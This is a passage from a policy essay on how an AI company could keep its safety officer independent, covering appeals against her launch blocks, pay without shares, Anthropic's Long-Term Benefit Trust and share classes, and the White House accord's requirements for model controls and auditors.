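Letting the company appeal is a better check on Nora than giving her a few shares so that delays cost her money, which would bring back the original problem. Her block on a launch would stand for, say, ten days while the disinterested directors heard from her and from the launch team. The directors could overrule her in writing, and the company would publish how often they did. She would also have to name the test or repair that would change her mind, and her block would lapse after 30 days unless she renewed it with fresh reasons. A company could turn the appeal into a formality by choosing directors who always side with the launch team, but it would then have to publish an embarrassing record, such as 12 reversals in 12 appeals.

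Concern for her professional reputation should also restrain her, as long as other experts can read her reasons. An officer who blocks three launches over faults that nobody else can find will lose their respect. But the same concern could also push her to block launches without good reason, since some safety researchers admire toughness for its own sake.

Accidents are too rare to judge a safety officer by her past decisions. If each launch she approved carried a 6% risk of an accident, she would still have about an 8% chance of getting through 40 launches without one. And when she blocks a launch, nobody learns whether it would have caused an accident.

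She could make more testable predictions instead, such as how many ways around the safeguards outsiders will find in the first month. Reviewers would soon have enough predictions to see whether she is usually too pessimistic. They could also have outside experts judge a random sample of her cases without seeing her decisions. If eight out of ten experts would have approved a launch she blocked, she should have to explain the difference. Their disagreement wouldn't prove her wrong, because she may have noticed something they missed.

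### Would good people take the job?

At today's share price, Nora would earn $2.2 million less than she would on the usual offer, and the gap would be much larger if the company did well. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so a $5 million grant from the start of the year could have grown to $15 million or more. Some excellent candidates would turn down her package.

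The company could afford to raise officers' pay. Fifty officers at $1.2 million a year would cost $60 million, about eight hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. But no sensible amount of cash can match the gain on shares that quadruple in price, and paying Nora further above what she could earn elsewhere would give her more to lose by annoying the company.

Many people already accept much less than this to work on AI safety. Governments and nonprofits have recruited senior researchers from OpenAI for a fraction of the pay, and Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. The package might improve the applicant pool, because people who mainly want to get rich will apply for other jobs. But it could also attract people who are already rich or who expect AI companies to fail, and neither trait makes someone a good judge of test results. The company could limit this risk by applying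 these terms only to the few people who make the final safety judgement.

Others object that an independent officer will know too little. NASA's experience before the loss of *Columbia* makes this a strong objection to relying only on officers employed by an outside organization. It is a much weaker objection to Nora's package, because she would still be an employee who works on site and has access to the models.

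Nora's colleagues could still shut her out. Going by the holdings reported after Anthropic's listing, a 3% fall in its share price would cost employees there an average of $1.3 million each, while an officer on Nora's terms would lose nothing. Some would surely resent that, and they could stop inviting the officer to meetings or mentioning odd results to her over lunch.

The company can give the safety officer automatic access to every test result and training log, and let her report refused requests straight to the directors. It can also refuse to launch a model until she confirms in writing that she has seen everything she asked for. But a colleague's remark that "the model did something weird last night" may be more useful than any log, and no contract can make people volunteer it. Putting the whole testing team on similar terms would make her less isolated, although the team might then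 be cut off from the rest of the company.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could oversee such terms. Its trustees are financially disinterested and hold a special share, Class T, which has no economic value but lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Zinner, one of those four seats needs additional approval, so the trustees can fill only three on their own.

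The trust has seats for five trustees, and one is empty. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four members as Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. A trustee who wants to stay therefore has to satisfy the other trustees, which is safer than having to satisfy the founders, but a like-minded group can keep choosing people like themselves.

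The trustees don't manage safety officers. They have no role in daily management or in setting strategy, according to Anthropic's filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. To protect someone like Nora, Anthropic would have to give the directors they choose power over her pay and removal, and ensure that those directors own no shares.

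The founders and employees hold special shares that can limit the trust's power. The founders jointly hold the single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and so elects the other three directors. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. Employees hold Class E shares, which vote only on certain protections. In September, before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company planned to use these shares as tie-breakers on some issues.

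Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both groups would lose large amounts of money from a long delay. If the trust's directors backed a safety officer in a serious dispute, the founders and employees could override them and would have the most to gain from doing so.

Someone should arguably be able to overrule the trust, because trustees can be wrong and a company needs some way to correct them. Fortune (2026) quotes the law professor Jesse Fried on the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could do what it wanted "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever", the owner. In the dispute that followed, several US states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings. But people without shares, such as a court or a second panel, could overrule the trustees instead.

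Formal powers may not decide the outcome anyway. Anthropic's staff could exert pressure without their Class E votes by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did when its board dismissed Sam Altman.

Lichtenberg notes that, because of the founders' share, a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. So if a founder serves as Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic could ask that person to move nearly all of their wealth out of the company without weakening the founders' control.

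Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support his view. They could judge whether the company was treating an officer fairly, but would need help to judge whether she was right about a model.

### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made safety promises to the US government when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who assesses them, and an independent committee of directors who receive reports from all three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

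The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reported that they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by then.

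The reports to directors could help someone like Nora, because her findings could reach the board without depending on the chief executive's summary. But neither the accord nor the December deadlines cover how companies pay the internal team, who can dismiss its members, or whether those members and the outside auditors may own the company's shares. A company could pay its team mostly in stock, have the team's head report to the executive in charge of launches, and still comply in full.

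The standards due in January could fill that gap, though the White House has described them as standards for controls on models, not for the people who check the models. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's AI task force, knows rules for checkers well because he used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the ban on auditors owning their clients' shares.

The commitments are voluntary, and Trump called the accord morally binding but said that AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the companies will hire the auditors themselves and have four weeks to find one, they may well prefer an auditor who is easy to work with.
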